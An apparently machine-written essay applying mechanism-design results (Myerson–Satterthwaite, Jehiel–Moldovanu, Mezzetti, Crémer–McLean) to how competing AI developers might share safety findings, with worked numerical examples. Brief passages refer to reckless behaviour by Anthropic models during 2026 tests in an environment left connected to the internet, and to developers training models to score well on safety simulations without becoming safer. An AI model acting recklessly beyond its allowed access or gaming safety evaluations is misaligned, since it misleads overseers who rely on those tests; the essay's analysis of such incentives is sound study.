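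If findings were worth 2t or more to the receiver, a price of 1 would bring out all of them, because they would then be worth at least 1 on average. In this example, sharing therefore jumps from none to complete when the receiver's value reaches 2t. A subsidy could make up the shortfall in the receiver's value. At a price of 1, the receiver would pay the 0.75 that the average finding is worth to it, and an outsider would have to add 0.25. That 0.25 equals the two companies' entire average gain from sharing, so a government would have reason to pay it only if the public also benefited.

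Akerlof's case is extreme because one side knows everything relevant and the other knows nothing. *Partnerships, lemons and efficient trade* (Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, 1999) treats his result and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem in one framework. It shows that efficient trade is harder to achieve than with private values when each party's valuation rises with the other's signal, and easier when it falls. A flaw that several developers share is an example of the harder case, because a worse finding by one of them makes a repair more valuable to all. Thomas Gresik had studied trade with private information on both sides in 1991, including what the parties can achieve when full efficiency is impossible.

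Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependent Bilateral Trade*, measure how much each party's own signal contributes to its value. When the seller is fully informed, a mechanism can guarantee a share of the ideal total value that grows roughly in proportion to how well informed the buyer is. A finding should therefore be easier to sell to a developer that has already tested its own model for the same flaw.

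Better information on one side does not always help, however. If the buyer is fully informed and the seller only partly, in some cases no truthful mechanism guarantees any fixed share of the ideal value, because the buyer's acceptance suggests that the object is worth more to the seller than the seller had thought. Similarly, if a competitor eagerly accepted a developer's offer of a finding that the developer had considered minor, the developer might conclude that the finding points to a valuable line of research and withdraw the offer.

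Their positive results count the value the seller keeps, so a guarantee can hold even when no deal takes place. For example, they prove that when values depend linearly on signals, a posted price always secures a constant share of the ideal total value. The illustration above is linear, yet no deal takes place and the gain from exchange is zero. By sharing nothing, the holder still avoids an average loss from exposure of 0.5, which is two-thirds of the ideal 0.75.

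### Pools

So far one company has been the seller and the other the buyer. In a pool every member is both, which can change members' incentives. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied partners who jointly own an asset and want to give all of it to whoever values it most and compensate the others. Each partner's value is private and drawn independently from the same distribution. If one partner owns everything, no truthful and voluntary mechanism with a balanced budget is efficient, but an efficient one always exists if the partners own equal shares.

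The uniform case with two partners shows why. Whoever owns the asset at the start, giving it to the right partner gains them 1/6 on average. If one owns a share r and the other owns the rest, the rents they need for honesty come to

1/12 + (r − 1/2)²

Suppose two partners' values for an asset are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Giving the asset to whoever values it more then produces an expected gain of 1/6. For both to take part willingly and report truthfully, their expected gains must total at least 1/3 if one of them owns the whole asset, which is twice what is available. With equal shares the required total is only 1/12, which the gain more than covers. Efficient dissolution is possible as long as neither partner owns more than about 79%. A sole owner can only sell, so it always wants to overstate its value. A partner with half the asset and a middling value may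 end up buying or selling, so an overstatement that would help it as a seller would hurt it as a buyer.

Members of a pool may be in a similar position if they agree on a common scale of compensation before they know who will have most to report. A developer that argues for generous payments to those who disclose might have to make those payments itself. But this advantage depends heavily on private values. In an early abstract of their work, Fieseler and colleagues report that efficient dissolution can become impossible even when each partner's value depends only very slightly on the others' signals. A partner that buys learns that the others had poor signals and that its purchase is worth less than it expected, while a partner that sells learns that it has given up something good.

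Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, add that equal shares remain the best starting point when the partners' signals have identical distributions, even if full efficiency is impossible. This result does not extend to cases where only one partner is informed. Jehiel and Pauzner (2004), in *Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values*, consider an inventor who knows the prospects of a start-up and an investor who does not. In a wide class of such cases, the partners do best if one of them owns everything from the start. A pool in which one developer does nearly all the testing might resemble this case more than a partnership of equals.

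Findings also differ from a partnership's asset because all members can use the same one. Suppose each of n developers has one finding, with severities independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Members make no payments, and each discloses its finding to all the others. As before, the holder of a finding of severity t loses t by disclosing it, and each recipient gains 1.5t. A member therefore expects to gain 0.75 from each of the others. Even a developer with the worst possible finding, which loses 1 by disclosing it, is willing to join if 0.75(n − 1) is at least 1, which requires at least three members.

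A two-member pool loses its most serious findings first and then collapses altogether. Developers with findings above 0.75 stay out. The remaining findings are then worth about 0.56 on average, so developers with findings above 0.56 stay out too, and this continues until nobody is left.

These results assume that a developer pays its exposure cost once, however many companies hear about the finding. That may be roughly true of a regulator's fine. Competitive harm and the danger of leaks are more likely to grow with each recipient. If disclosure costs t for every recipient, a holder of the worst finding loses 1 and gains 0.75 for each other member, and no pool is large enough to attract it. Between these extremes, suppose part of the cost recurs with each recipient and the rest arises only once:

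| Part of the exposure cost that recurs with each recipient | Members needed before a holder of the worst finding will join |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Half | 3 |
| 60% | 4 |
| 70% | 7 |
| 75% or more | No number is enough |

The exact figures depend on the illustration's invented values, but they give anyone designing a pool a reason to find out which losses from exposure recur before trying to recruit more members. A rule limiting what recipients could do with a finding might then achieve more than adding members.

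All of this concerns willingness to join and assumes that members then disclose everything, but they have an incentive to withhold findings. In the three-member pool, a developer with the worst finding gains 0.5 if it discloses and 1.5 if it claims to have found nothing. If every member does this, the pool has nothing to distribute. Expelling members that report nothing would not solve the problem, since a member could keep its place by reporting something trivial.

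### Signing before testing

Developers can avoid some of these problems by making their agreement before any of them has private information. In the private-values case, this is enough to restore full efficiency. Myerson and Satterthwaite acknowledge that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already devised truthful, efficient mechanisms with balanced budgets. But some parties expect to lose from these mechanisms once they know their own values.

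In the uniform case, one rule of this kind has the holder share whenever v is greater than c, and the receiver pay 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not it gets the finding. Each party does best on average by reporting honestly. A holder with cost c then expects to gain (1 − c)²/2 − 1/12, and a receiver with value v expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12. Before either knows its own figure, each expects to gain 1/12, so together they collect the full 1/6. If they wait to sign until they know their figures, a holder with c above about 0.59 or a receiver with v below about 0.41 will refuse.

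Early agreement also avoids the refusal to deal in the lemons illustration. Before the test, the holder expects to lose 0.5 by disclosing the finding, and the receiver expects the finding to be worth 0.75. They could agree on a fee of 0.6 for whatever the test reveals, giving expected gains of 0.1 to the holder and 0.15 to the receiver. Jehiel and Pauzner show more generally that, with interdependent values, a round of trade before anyone is informed can improve the final outcome. With private values, this early round can make the outcome worse if it leaves one party as sole owner and a further trade later becomes desirable.

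But a promise to disclose findings is harder to enforce than a promise to sell ordinary property. If someone agrees to sell a car before learning its condition, the buyer can see whether the car arrives. A developer that promises to disclose whatever it finds can run the test, discover something with an exposure cost of 0.9, and report that it found nothing. It keeps the fee of 0.6 and avoids the loss of 0.9. Signing before the test makes the developer willing to join but doesn't remove its gain from withholding.

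Making the fee depend on the report creates other problems. If the receiver pays only when it gets a finding, the holder still withholds any finding whose disclosure would harm it by more than the payment is worth. If the receiver pays more for findings that the holder describes as serious, the holder can exaggerate, unless the receiver can check the claim against hard evidence. The closest equivalent to handing over the car in advance might be to let an outside evaluator run the test and send the results to both companies at once. The developer would then give up control of the finding before knowing what it was. Irregular's arrangement did not do this, because its customers decided when to disclose.

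The model also requires the receiver to sign before the holder knows anything that distinguishes it from other developers. This is hard to arrange because companies test their models throughout training and already know a good deal about their own weaknesses. A company that suspects trouble would be less willing to promise disclosure, and others could learn something from its reluctance. An agreement about models that nobody has begun to train would come closer to meeting this condition than one about models nearly ready for release.

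### Decisions that need everyone's consent

Some responses to a finding work only if every developer takes part, such as a joint delay or a safeguard that all of them must adopt and pay for. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a group that must decide yes or no on a change, where every member has to agree for it to go ahead. Each member privately knows how much it would gain or lose, and these values are independent. Under mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees on a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows. They also give an example where this happens even though everyone knows that the change is worthwhile.

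Suppose a common safeguard costs 0.25 per developer, and each developer's gain from it is uniform between 0 and 1. The average gain is twice the cost, so the safeguard is more likely to be worth building in a larger group. If the members split the cost equally and each has a veto, all agree 56% of the time in a group of two, 24% in a group of five and 6% in a group of ten. Charging less to members with small gains helps little in a large group. One member's reported gain has little effect on whether the project goes ahead, so every member can claim a small gain at almost no risk, and the group cannot raise the money.

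A larger membership made the information pool more attractive because the pool could operate without a developer that refused to join, and that developer lost access to everyone else's findings. When each member has a veto, however, one refusal stops the whole project.

Competition is another reason large markets usually perform well. Ausubel and colleagues report that when equal numbers of buyers and sellers trade at a price that balances supply and demand, the loss from private information shrinks with the square of the number on each side. In such markets the goods are interchangeable and values are private, so a seller that asks too much loses its buyer to another seller. But a receiver that needs to know about one particular flaw may have only one possible supplier.

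*Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) suggests that large numbers may instead provide a way round the two-party impossibility, at least in a single sale between two sides that each have many self-interested members. In the safeguard example, larger numbers would help if the developers signed before learning their own gains. Each would expect to gain 0.25 from the project, and none would yet have a reason to use its veto. Few companies build frontier models, so Mailath and Postlewaite's large-group limit indicates only the direction of the problem. But with equal shares and a veto, even a group of five would reject the safeguard about three times in four.

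## Findings with several dimensions, and payments made after the outcome is known

The bargains in the last section failed partly because either company could refuse a deal and no outsider added money. A government could remove both obstacles by making participation compulsory and paying any subsidy the mechanism needed. With private values, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism would then produce honest reports and efficient decisions. With interdependent values, achieving both depends largely on whether a single number can describe what each developer has found.

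### Findings that a single number can describe

When values are interdependent, a party's report changes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism's estimate of the loss the party must pay for, which gives the party a new reason to lie.

In the shared safeguard example, with signals of 8 for A and 2 for B, suppose each developer now suffers all the harm from the flaws it found and half the harm from those the other found. A rebuild costs A 3 and B 9, so A gains 8 + 1 − 3 = 6 and B loses 9 − 2 − 4 = 3. The rebuild is efficient because A's gain exceeds B's loss, and the ordinary rule charges A 3, the amount B loses. But A can save 1 by exaggerating its signal to 10, which makes B's loss appear to be only 2.

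The remedy is to calculate the charge from the lowest signal that would have led to the same decision. Given B's signal of 2, a rebuild is efficient whenever A's signal is at least 6. At exactly 6, B would lose 4, so A pays 4 however far above 6 it reports. A's net gain is 2, and exaggerating no longer reduces the charge. If A's signal had been 5, a rebuild would have gained it only 3, less than the charge, so it would have had no reason to exaggerate.

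B's payment follows the same rule. Given A's signal of 8, a rebuild is efficient even if B's signal is 0, and in that case A would gain 5. B therefore receives 5, which turns its loss of 3 into a gain of 2. The mediator collects 4 and pays out 5, so this mechanism also needs outside money.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, proved that a generalised Vickrey payment of this kind makes auctions efficient, building on work that Eric Maskin had published in 1992. The winner pays what the object would have been worth to it at the lowest signal with which it could still have won. The proof requires that, wherever bidders i and j tie for the highest value,

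∂vᵢ/∂sᵢ > ∂vⱼ/∂sᵢ

A small rise in a bidder's signal must raise the bidder's own value more than its competitor's. A weaker condition is enough for joint decisions such as the rebuild. If a rise in a developer's signal makes an option more attractive to that developer, it must also make the option more attractive to the group. The example meets this condition because each extra unit of A's signal raises A's gain from a rebuild by 1 and the total gain by 1.5.

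Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate what happens otherwise with two companies competing to drill for oil. Only driller 1 knows the amount of oil, s. Driller 1's profit from drilling would be 2s − 1, and driller 2's would be 3s − 2, so driller 1 should get the rights if s is between ½ and 1, and driller 2 if s is above 1. Suppose s is either 0.8 or 1.2, and the auctioneer pays driller 1 a reward that depends on its report. If s is 1.2, driller 1 gives up a profit of 1.4 by being honest, so the reward for reporting 1.2 must be at least 1.4 higher than the reward for reporting 0.8. But if s is 0.8, driller 1 would claim 1.2 if the difference were more than 0.6, so no pair of rewards makes it report honestly in both cases.

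A finding about a dangerous capability could create the same conflict. Suppose a joint delay costs the developer s in lost profit, which is higher for a more capable model, and is worth 2s − 3 to a competitor that needs time to prepare its defences. The delay is efficient when s is above 3. A payment of 3 for agreeing to it would attract exactly the developers for which the delay is inefficient, those with s below 3. A higher payment would also attract some developers for which the delay is efficient, but it would still attract all those for which it is inefficient.

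Even where the condition holds, the mediator in the rebuild example has to know how each company's gain depends on the other's findings. Dasgupta and Maskin avoid this requirement by letting each bidder submit a schedule of what it would bid for each possible value to its competitor. Suppose companies A and B bid for an outside testing team's only free week, and each values the week at its own signal plus half the other's. With signals of 8 and 2, A offers 6 plus half of B's value, and B offers 1.5 plus half of A's. Only values of 9 for A and 6 for B fit both schedules, so A wins. A pays 3, the lowest fixed bid that would have tied with B's, because B's schedule gives 1.5 plus half of 3. The auctioneer doesn't need to know about the companies' businesses, but each company still has to know something about the other's values to write its schedule.

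This mechanism does not depend on anyone's beliefs about how likely each signal is, which would be useful for findings that nobody has seen before. But Chung and Ely (2019) point out that generalised Vickrey mechanisms like this one have many equilibria besides the honest one, most of them inefficient. Developers that expected each other to distort their reports might settle into one of these.

### Findings with two parts

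Suppose instead that a developer's finding has two parts, which only the holder knows. Part a measures a risk to the holder's systems alone, and part b a risk that a rival shares. A joint fix gives the holder a + b − 5 and the rival 2b − 3. The total gain is a + 3b − 8, so the fix is efficient when a + 3b is above 8.

| Finding (a, b) | Holder's gain from the fix | Rival's gain | Total | Better decision |
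|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 | No fix |
| (1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | Fix |

The holder loses 1 from the fix in both cases, so it will accept the same offers in both. A mediator can ask for a and b separately, but the holder will give whichever answer gets it better terms, and its ranking of the terms depends only on a + b.

At a payment of exactly 1, a holder with either finding is indifferent and so has no reason to lie. At the same payment, however, a holder with (3.5, 1) would insist on an inefficient fix, and a holder with (1, 2.5) would refuse an efficient one. Any price divides the possible findings along a line where a + b is constant, but efficiency requires dividing them along the line a + 3b = 8. A subsidy can shift the first line, but neither a subsidy nor compulsory participation changes its slope.

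The loss from this problem can be modest. If a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 4, the best truthful rule pays the holder 1 for a fix, and the fix goes ahead whenever a + b is above 4. That rule makes the wrong decision one time in six but achieves 86% of the gains from perfect decisions. With no payment, the holder would agree only when a + b is above 5, and the two companies would get 72% of those gains. If the fix's effect on the rival were a tenth as large, the best truthful rule would lose less than 1% of the gains.

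Dasgupta and Maskin give a similar example in which two drillers each know their own drilling costs and the amount of oil in one half of a field. A driller that expects 5 units in its half and has costs of 3 has the same reasons for bidding as one that expects 9 units and has costs of 7. If the competitor's costs are 5, the driller should win the rights in the first case and lose them in the second, but no auction can produce both outcomes.

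AI developers' findings plausibly have this structure. A developer that is reluctant to join a common fix may have found only a mild flaw, or a severe one that would be expensive to repair in its own product, and a competitor would like to know which. Bikhchandani's *Ex-Post Implementation in Environments with Private Goods* (2006) describes the general case, in which an agent's information has a private part and a common part. Other agents care only about the common part, so no single number can contain everything that matters to everyone.

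Anthropic's test incidents of 2026 are a real example of a finding with several parts. Irregular's other customers needed a warning about the internet connection that Irregular had left open, while the recklessness of Anthropic's models was mainly a problem for Anthropic's own training. Other developers had no need to know about the third part, the harm from the publicity. A single severity score would have combined all three.

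### The Jehiel–Moldovanu theorem

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that the conflict in the two-part example is typical. Their model has these features:

- A group chooses among several options, and each party's gain from an option depends on signals that different parties hold.
- The signals of different parties are independent, and at least one party's signal has more than one part.
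- Payments can be of any size, and outsiders can add any amount of money.
- Nobody has a right to refuse.

Under these conditions, an efficient and truthful mechanism can exist only if the holder and the group would trade one part of the signal for another at the same rate. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this requirement a congruence condition. The illustration fails it because the holder counts a unit of b as equal to one unit of a, while the group counts it as equal to three. Weights picked at random would satisfy the condition with probability zero. The theorem applies even if honesty only has to be best on average.

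One exception is private values, because if the rival's gain did not depend on b, the holder's trade-off would also be the group's. The other is symmetry. If the fix gave the rival a + b − 3, the total would be 2(a + b) − 8, and a price could separate the findings correctly. Two developers with nearly identical products might come close to this, but the symmetry would not be exact if a flaw mattered somewhat more to one of them.

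The illustration is a simple case because one part of the finding has no effect on the rival. In the theorem's main case, set out in an earlier version of the paper (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999), each part concerns a different option and can affect everybody. One part might show how useful a patch would be, and another how useful a delay would be. The proof relies on the fact that, in any truthful mechanism, raising the first part and then the second must change the holder's expected gain by the same amount as raising them in the opposite order. This restricts how the probability of each option can vary with these parts, and an efficient rule breaks the restriction unless the two rates of trade match.

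The best imperfect mechanism is also harder to find when there are more than two options. With two options, such as fixing or not fixing, a mediator can replace the holder's signal with the single number that determines the holder's choices, here a + b, and then use a generalised Vickrey payment. Dasgupta and Maskin show that this gives the best result possible with honest reporting in a broad class of auctions. Jehiel and Moldovanu explain that if a party cares about three or more options, the mediator generally cannot work out the right single number in advance. Developers choosing among a patch, a delay and a withdrawal from sale would face this problem.

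Deciding about each finding separately could sometimes avoid this problem. Jehiel and Moldovanu's later survey, *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (2006), makes an exception for sales of several objects that are separable, for instance because no buyer cares what the others receive and no object changes the value of another. Competing developers are unlikely to qualify, since each cares a good deal about whether its rivals also get a finding.

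Independence is the assumption most open to doubt, and Jehiel and Moldovanu themselves call it seriously restrictive. They suspected that correlated signals would allow some positive results, and the next section covers mechanisms that use such signals.

### Honesty for every combination of findings

The theorem allows truthful mechanisms that are less than fully efficient, such as the payment of 1 in the illustration. Far fewer mechanisms qualify if honesty has to be best for every combination of findings. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) shows that, in generic settings with multidimensional signals and interdependent values, the only deterministic rules that meet this ex-post requirement choose the same option whatever the parties report. A group could agree always to patch or never to patch, but it could not make the decision depend on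 the findings. The result does not cover rules that use lotteries.

The reason is that A and B must both be indifferent between two options all along the boundary of findings where a rule switches from one to the other. Otherwise, given the other's findings, a developer would misreport to get the option it preferred. The mediator can adjust each developer's payment according to the other's report, but these adjustments are usually too limited to make both developers indifferent along the same boundary.

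The gains in the fix illustration are simple sums, which is one of the exceptions. Even if both developers held findings of that form, a mediator could find payments that led each to be honest about its own a + b. This can fail when one party's findings change how much the other cares about each part of its own. *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (2006), a short note by the same economists, gives an example in which two bidders each have signals p and c, and the object is worth a bidder's own p plus the product of the two c signals. A bidder gives its own c as much weight as its p if the competitor's c is 1, but only a tenth as much if the competitor's c is 0.1. No rule that always allocates the object to one of the two bidders and takes any account of their signals passes the ex-post test. Bikhchandani found that rules that use the signals can pass in this example if the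 seller may keep the object.

In the same example, an ordinary second-price auction still has an equilibrium in which the bids respond to both signals and neither bidder regrets its bid after seeing the other's. A bidder may have regrets only if it learns the signals behind the competitor's bid. This suggests that a mechanism that announced only a decision could sometimes succeed where full disclosure would fail. However, members of a pool of developers usually want the content of the findings. Their regrets would matter if they could revise their reports, or if they had some idea of each other's findings beforehand.

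### Mezzetti's two-stage mechanism

In all these results, payments depend only on what the parties report before the decision. Dasgupta and Maskin's first drilling example assumes that only the winning driller can monitor how much oil there turns out to be. Suppose instead that the auctioneer could measure the oil afterwards and pay driller 1 an amount equal to driller 2's profit whenever driller 2 got the rights. If there are 0.8 units, driller 1 earns 0.6 by drilling and 0.4 by passing the rights to driller 2. If there are 1.2 units, it earns 1.4 by drilling and 1.6 by passing them on. It now does best by telling the truth in both cases.

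The economist Claudio Mezzetti turned this idea into a general mechanism in 2004. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, describe its two stages, which work as follows:

1. Each party reports its signal.
2. The mediator chooses the decision that would be efficient if the reports were true, and the parties carry it out.
3. Each party sees how much it has gained or lost and reports the amount.
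4. The mediator pays each party the sum of the gains that the others reported, minus an amount that the party's own reports cannot affect.

A party's own gain plus this payment equals the group's total gain, minus the fixed deduction. The party therefore wants the mediator to make the efficient decision, so it reports its signal honestly at the first stage.

In the two-part illustration, a holder with the finding (1, 3) reports it and the fix goes ahead. The holder loses 1, the rival reports a gain of 3, and the mediator pays the holder 3, for a net gain of 2. A holder with (3, 1) could bring about the same fix by claiming to have (1, 3), but the rival would then lose 1 and report the loss, and the holder would have to pay 1 on top of its own loss of 1. The rival's report therefore lets the mediator tell the two findings apart, which it could not do from the holder's preferences alone.

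The third step is the weak point, because a party's payment does not depend on the gain it reports there, so it has no reason either to lie or to be honest. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* calls this a major weakness and proposes a modified mechanism in which honesty at the second stage is strictly better than lying.

Relying on indifference is especially risky between competitors. If the rival reports a gain of 0 when it has really gained 3, it deprives the holder of 3 and loses nothing itself. Reporting the true gain might also amount to admitting that the rival's own product had contained a serious flaw. A holder that expects an understatement has less reason to be honest at the first stage. A modified mechanism would help only if its reward for honesty outweighed the rival's motives for understating its gain.

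According to Bergemann and colleagues, Jehiel and Moldovanu also objected in 2005 that parties may have only a noisy and subjective idea of how much they have gained. A developer that repairs a flaw may never learn whether anyone would have exploited it, so even an honest report of its gain could be little more than a guess.

The mediator also needs a way to fund its payments to the holder. If the rival supplied the money by paying its own reported gain, it could save money by understating that gain. With a and b uniform between 0 and 4, the payments average about 1.46. Each company could pay a fixed fee of 0.73 before the test to cover this average, which would leave the holder with an expected gain of 0.82 and the rival with 0.73. The mediator would still need reserves, because the payments vary from case to case. A holder that already knew its finding was too mild to justify a fix would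 refuse to join, because it would expect nothing in return for the fee.

Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, found that Mezzetti's mechanism was efficient and truthful in an example with one buyer and one seller, but never guaranteed voluntary trade. The mechanism therefore resolves the objection about multidimensional signals but not the participation problem from the previous section.

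### Using later data in place of a second report

Bergemann and colleagues do without the second report. In their model, each party has private information about its own preferences and a fact that affects everyone, called the state. For developers, the state might be how often a flaw causes trouble, and the preferences would include each company's exposure cost. They show that mechanisms that use only reports can fail even when each party's evidence about the state is a single number and other conditions are favourable.

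In their alternative, the mediator makes the decision from the reports and then waits for data about the state. For each party, it uses the data and the reported preferences to calculate how much the decision was worth to the others, and sets that party's payment accordingly. No one else needs to measure the holder's loss from exposure, because the holder bears it and already takes it into account. An urgent fix needn't wait for the data, since only the payments depend on them.

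If the data reveal the state exactly, honesty is best for every combination of reports. It is also best with noisy data if the estimate is right on average and each party's gain rises in a straight line with the state. Suppose b is really 3 and the mediator's estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 4. The rival's gain of 2b − 3 then appears to be 1 or 5, which average to the true gain of 3. But if the gain were b², the estimated gains would be 4 and 16, averaging 10, when the true gain is 9. The holder would expect to receive 1 too much and might push for a fix that was not worthwhile. Such errors could matter for AI findings, because several flaws together may do far more harm than the sum of their separate harms.

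As more data bring an estimate closer to the truth, the most a party could gain by lying shrinks towards zero. Under suitable conditions, it shrinks at essentially the same rate as the estimate converges.

Online advertising already uses payments of this type. Advertisers have some information about how often people will click on an advert, and they often pay per click, so the payment depends on what users do after the advert appears. Bergemann and colleagues find that a suitable payment per click achieves efficiency when all advertisers have the same click rate. When each advertiser has its own rate, the payments per click that a platform could use in practice are open to manipulation. By analogy, paying a developer for each incident its warning uncovers should work best for a flaw that is about equally likely to cause incidents at every company.

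The model also assumes that everyone knows how the data are generated. Developers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and who looks for incidents, and they would need data that neither the holder nor the recipient could distort.

### Which outcomes developers can observe in time

The times in this table are rough judgements, since no study has measured them:

| Outcome | When someone could observe it | What could distort a payment |
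|---|---|---|
| A reported jailbreak works on the recipient's model | Within hours or days | The recipient could patch its model before the test |
| Old logs contain similar incidents | Within days or weeks | The search could miss incidents, or the recipient could hide them |
| Failures become rarer after a fix | After some months | Models and users change over the same period |
| A fix prevented a catastrophe | Never directly | Nobody sees what would have happened without the fix |

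A log search is among the best candidates, because it reveals harm that has already happened. Anthropic's first review took only about a day, so if Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed on a payment for useful warnings, they could have calculated a first instalment that same week. That instalment would have been too low, because the review missed the incident from January, but a contract could add further payments if later searches found more.

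A recipient that had to pay for each incident would have a reason to search its logs carelessly. An outside evaluator could do the search instead, but Irregular would have been a poor choice to decide who owed what, because it had caused some of the incidents and depended on the developers for business.

For harms that have not yet happened, developers could measure how often a model behaves in a particular way in simulations before and after a fix. The gap between Claude Mythos 5 and the two newer models in Anthropic's simulation shows that these frequencies can differ enough to measure. More runs would make the estimates more precise but would not establish how much real harm a fix prevents. If payments depended on the simulated figure, a developer might train its model to do well in the simulation without making it much safer elsewhere.

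Catastrophes are the hardest case. Suppose a fix reduces the chance of a catastrophe over the next year from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a catastrophe would cost the other developers 10,000. The fix is then worth 9 to them on average. But the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that year is 99.9% without the fix and 99.99% with it, so a year with no catastrophe is almost no evidence that the fix worked.

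In theory, the mediator could wait and charge the holder the full 10,000 if a catastrophe occurred. The holder would then properly weigh the risk to others when deciding what to report. But a developer worth 500 could pay at most 500, so it would account for only a twentieth of the harm. A catastrophe might well also reduce the company's value before anyone could collect.

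## Using correlated findings to reward honest reports

The Myerson–Satterthwaite and Jehiel–Moldovanu theorems both assume that the parties' signals are independent. Developers' findings are often correlated, as the companies that used Irregular's faulty test environment learned in 2026. This correlation lets a mediator check one developer's report against another's without waiting to see what harm a flaw does.

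Two well-known results in auction theory rely on correlated signals and are easy to confuse. One shows how payments can reward honest reports. The other concerns how much information an auctioneer should publish, and has little bearing on rivals who share findings.

### Affiliation and what an auctioneer should publish

Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, gave auction theory its standard definition of affiliated signals. Take any two possible lists of the parties' signals, z and z′. Let z ∨ z′ be the list made of the higher entry in each position, and z ∧ z′ the list made of the lower entries. If f is the joint probability density, the signals are affiliated when

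f(z ∨ z′) · f(z ∧ z′) ≥ f(z) · f(z′)

for every such pair. Suppose each of two developers has either had an incident or not. The inequality then says that the probability that both have had one, times the probability that neither has, is at least the probability that only A has, times the probability that only B has. In the earlier calculation about a possible common fault, these probabilities are about 0.025, 0.907, 0.034 and 0.034. The left side is about 0.023 and the right side about 0.001, so the signals are affiliated.

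Milgrom and Weber apply the idea mainly to an auctioneer who holds information affiliated with the bidders' own, such as an expert appraisal. They proved that committing to publish all of it brings a higher expected price than concealing it, publishing only good news, summarising it roughly or adding noise. Economists call this result the linkage principle. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid and so profits when the runner-up has underestimated the object's value. When the winner's own estimate is high, a published appraisal tends to be favourable too, which pushes the runner-up's bid closer to the winner's.

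The result is about the auctioneer's revenue. In the basic model the same bidder wins whether or not the auctioneer publishes, so the higher price only moves money from the winner to the auctioneer. The auctioneer doesn't compete with the bidders and loses nothing when they become better informed.

Developers in a pool are more like the bidders, who in theory have a reason to keep their information secret. Milgrom and Weber report that a bidder's profit in a mineral-rights auction depends more on how private its information is than on how accurate it is. If two bidders hold the same good survey and a third has a worse one of its own, competition can wipe out the first two bidders' profits while the third still expects to make money.

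The linkage principle can fail even for auctioneers. *On the failure of the linkage principle in multi-unit auctions* (Perry and Reny, 1999) gives a counterexample in which an auctioneer selling several units lowers revenue by publishing affiliated information.

### Betting on another developer's result

The result that matters for developers comes from Crémer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist when Demands are Interdependent*. They asked how a seller could collect the full amount buyers were willing to pay when only the buyers knew that amount. Their model allows each buyer's value to depend on the others' signals. The method essentially attaches a bet to each party's report and uses the other parties' reports to determine who wins it.

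Suppose developers A and B each test for the same flaw. Each finds it half the time, and their results agree with probability 0.8. The mediator asks both for their results, pays each developer 1/3 if the reports match and charges each 4/3 if they don't. If B is honest, an honest A expects

0.8 × 1/3 − 0.2 × 4/3 = 0

If A reports the opposite of what it found, the chance of a match falls to 0.2 and A expects

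0.2 × 1/3 − 0.8 × 4/3 = −1

The bet therefore costs an honest developer nothing on average and costs a liar 1. If A would gain 6 by hiding a flaw, the mediator can multiply the stakes by a little more than 6. In general, if results agree with probability q, a bet that costs a liar 1 pays (1 − q)/(2q − 1) on a match and charges q/(2q − 1) otherwise:

| Probability that results agree | Payment on a match | Charge on a mismatch |
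|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.55 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| 0.51 | 24.50 | 25.50 |

In theory, any correlation is enough, however weak, because the mediator can always raise the stakes. Even a negative correlation works. If results agreed only 20% of the time, the mediator could reward mismatches. But if results are independent (q = 0.5), the mediator cannot use a bet to tell an honest report from a false one. This requirement also differs from affiliation, which independent signals satisfy, with the two sides of the inequality equal, and negatively correlated signals violate.

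Real incidents occur in far fewer than half of tests, so a realistic bet would have unequal stakes. In the common-fault calculation, B has an incident with probability 0.04 if A has none and 0.43 if A has one. The mediator could pay a developer that reports no incident about 0.09 if the other also reports none, and charge it about 2.5 if the other reports one. On average, an honest developer again breaks even and one that hides an incident loses 1.

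### What each developer has to believe about the others

A bet can separate two findings only if they lead their holder to expect different reports from the other parties. Let p(·|s) stand for a developer's beliefs about the others' signals when its own signal is s. The condition in Crémer and McLean's *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) is that, for every signal s′ and every set of weights cₛ ≥ 0,

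p(·|s′) ≠ Σ cₛ p(·|s), summed over all signals s other than s′

No finding, in other words, may produce beliefs that are a mixture of the beliefs other findings produce.

With two possible results, the condition requires only that the beliefs differ, but with three it can fail even when they do. Suppose A may find no flaw, a mild one or a severe one, and the chance that B finds a flaw is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 respectively. The belief for a mild flaw is the average of the other two. A bet attached to the report "mild" must be at even money to be fair to an honest developer. If the bet pays when B finds a flaw, a developer with a severe flaw profits by reporting a mild one, and if it pays when B finds nothing, a developer with no flaw does.

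Honesty is still achievable in this case, but it costs more. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, need the beliefs only to be different from one another. They pay each party by a spherical scoring rule, which divides the probability that its reported signal gave to what the others actually reported by the square root of the sum of the squares of all those probabilities. In the example, A's expected rewards are:

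| What A found | Reports no flaw | Reports a mild flaw | Reports a severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| A mild flaw | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| A severe flaw | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

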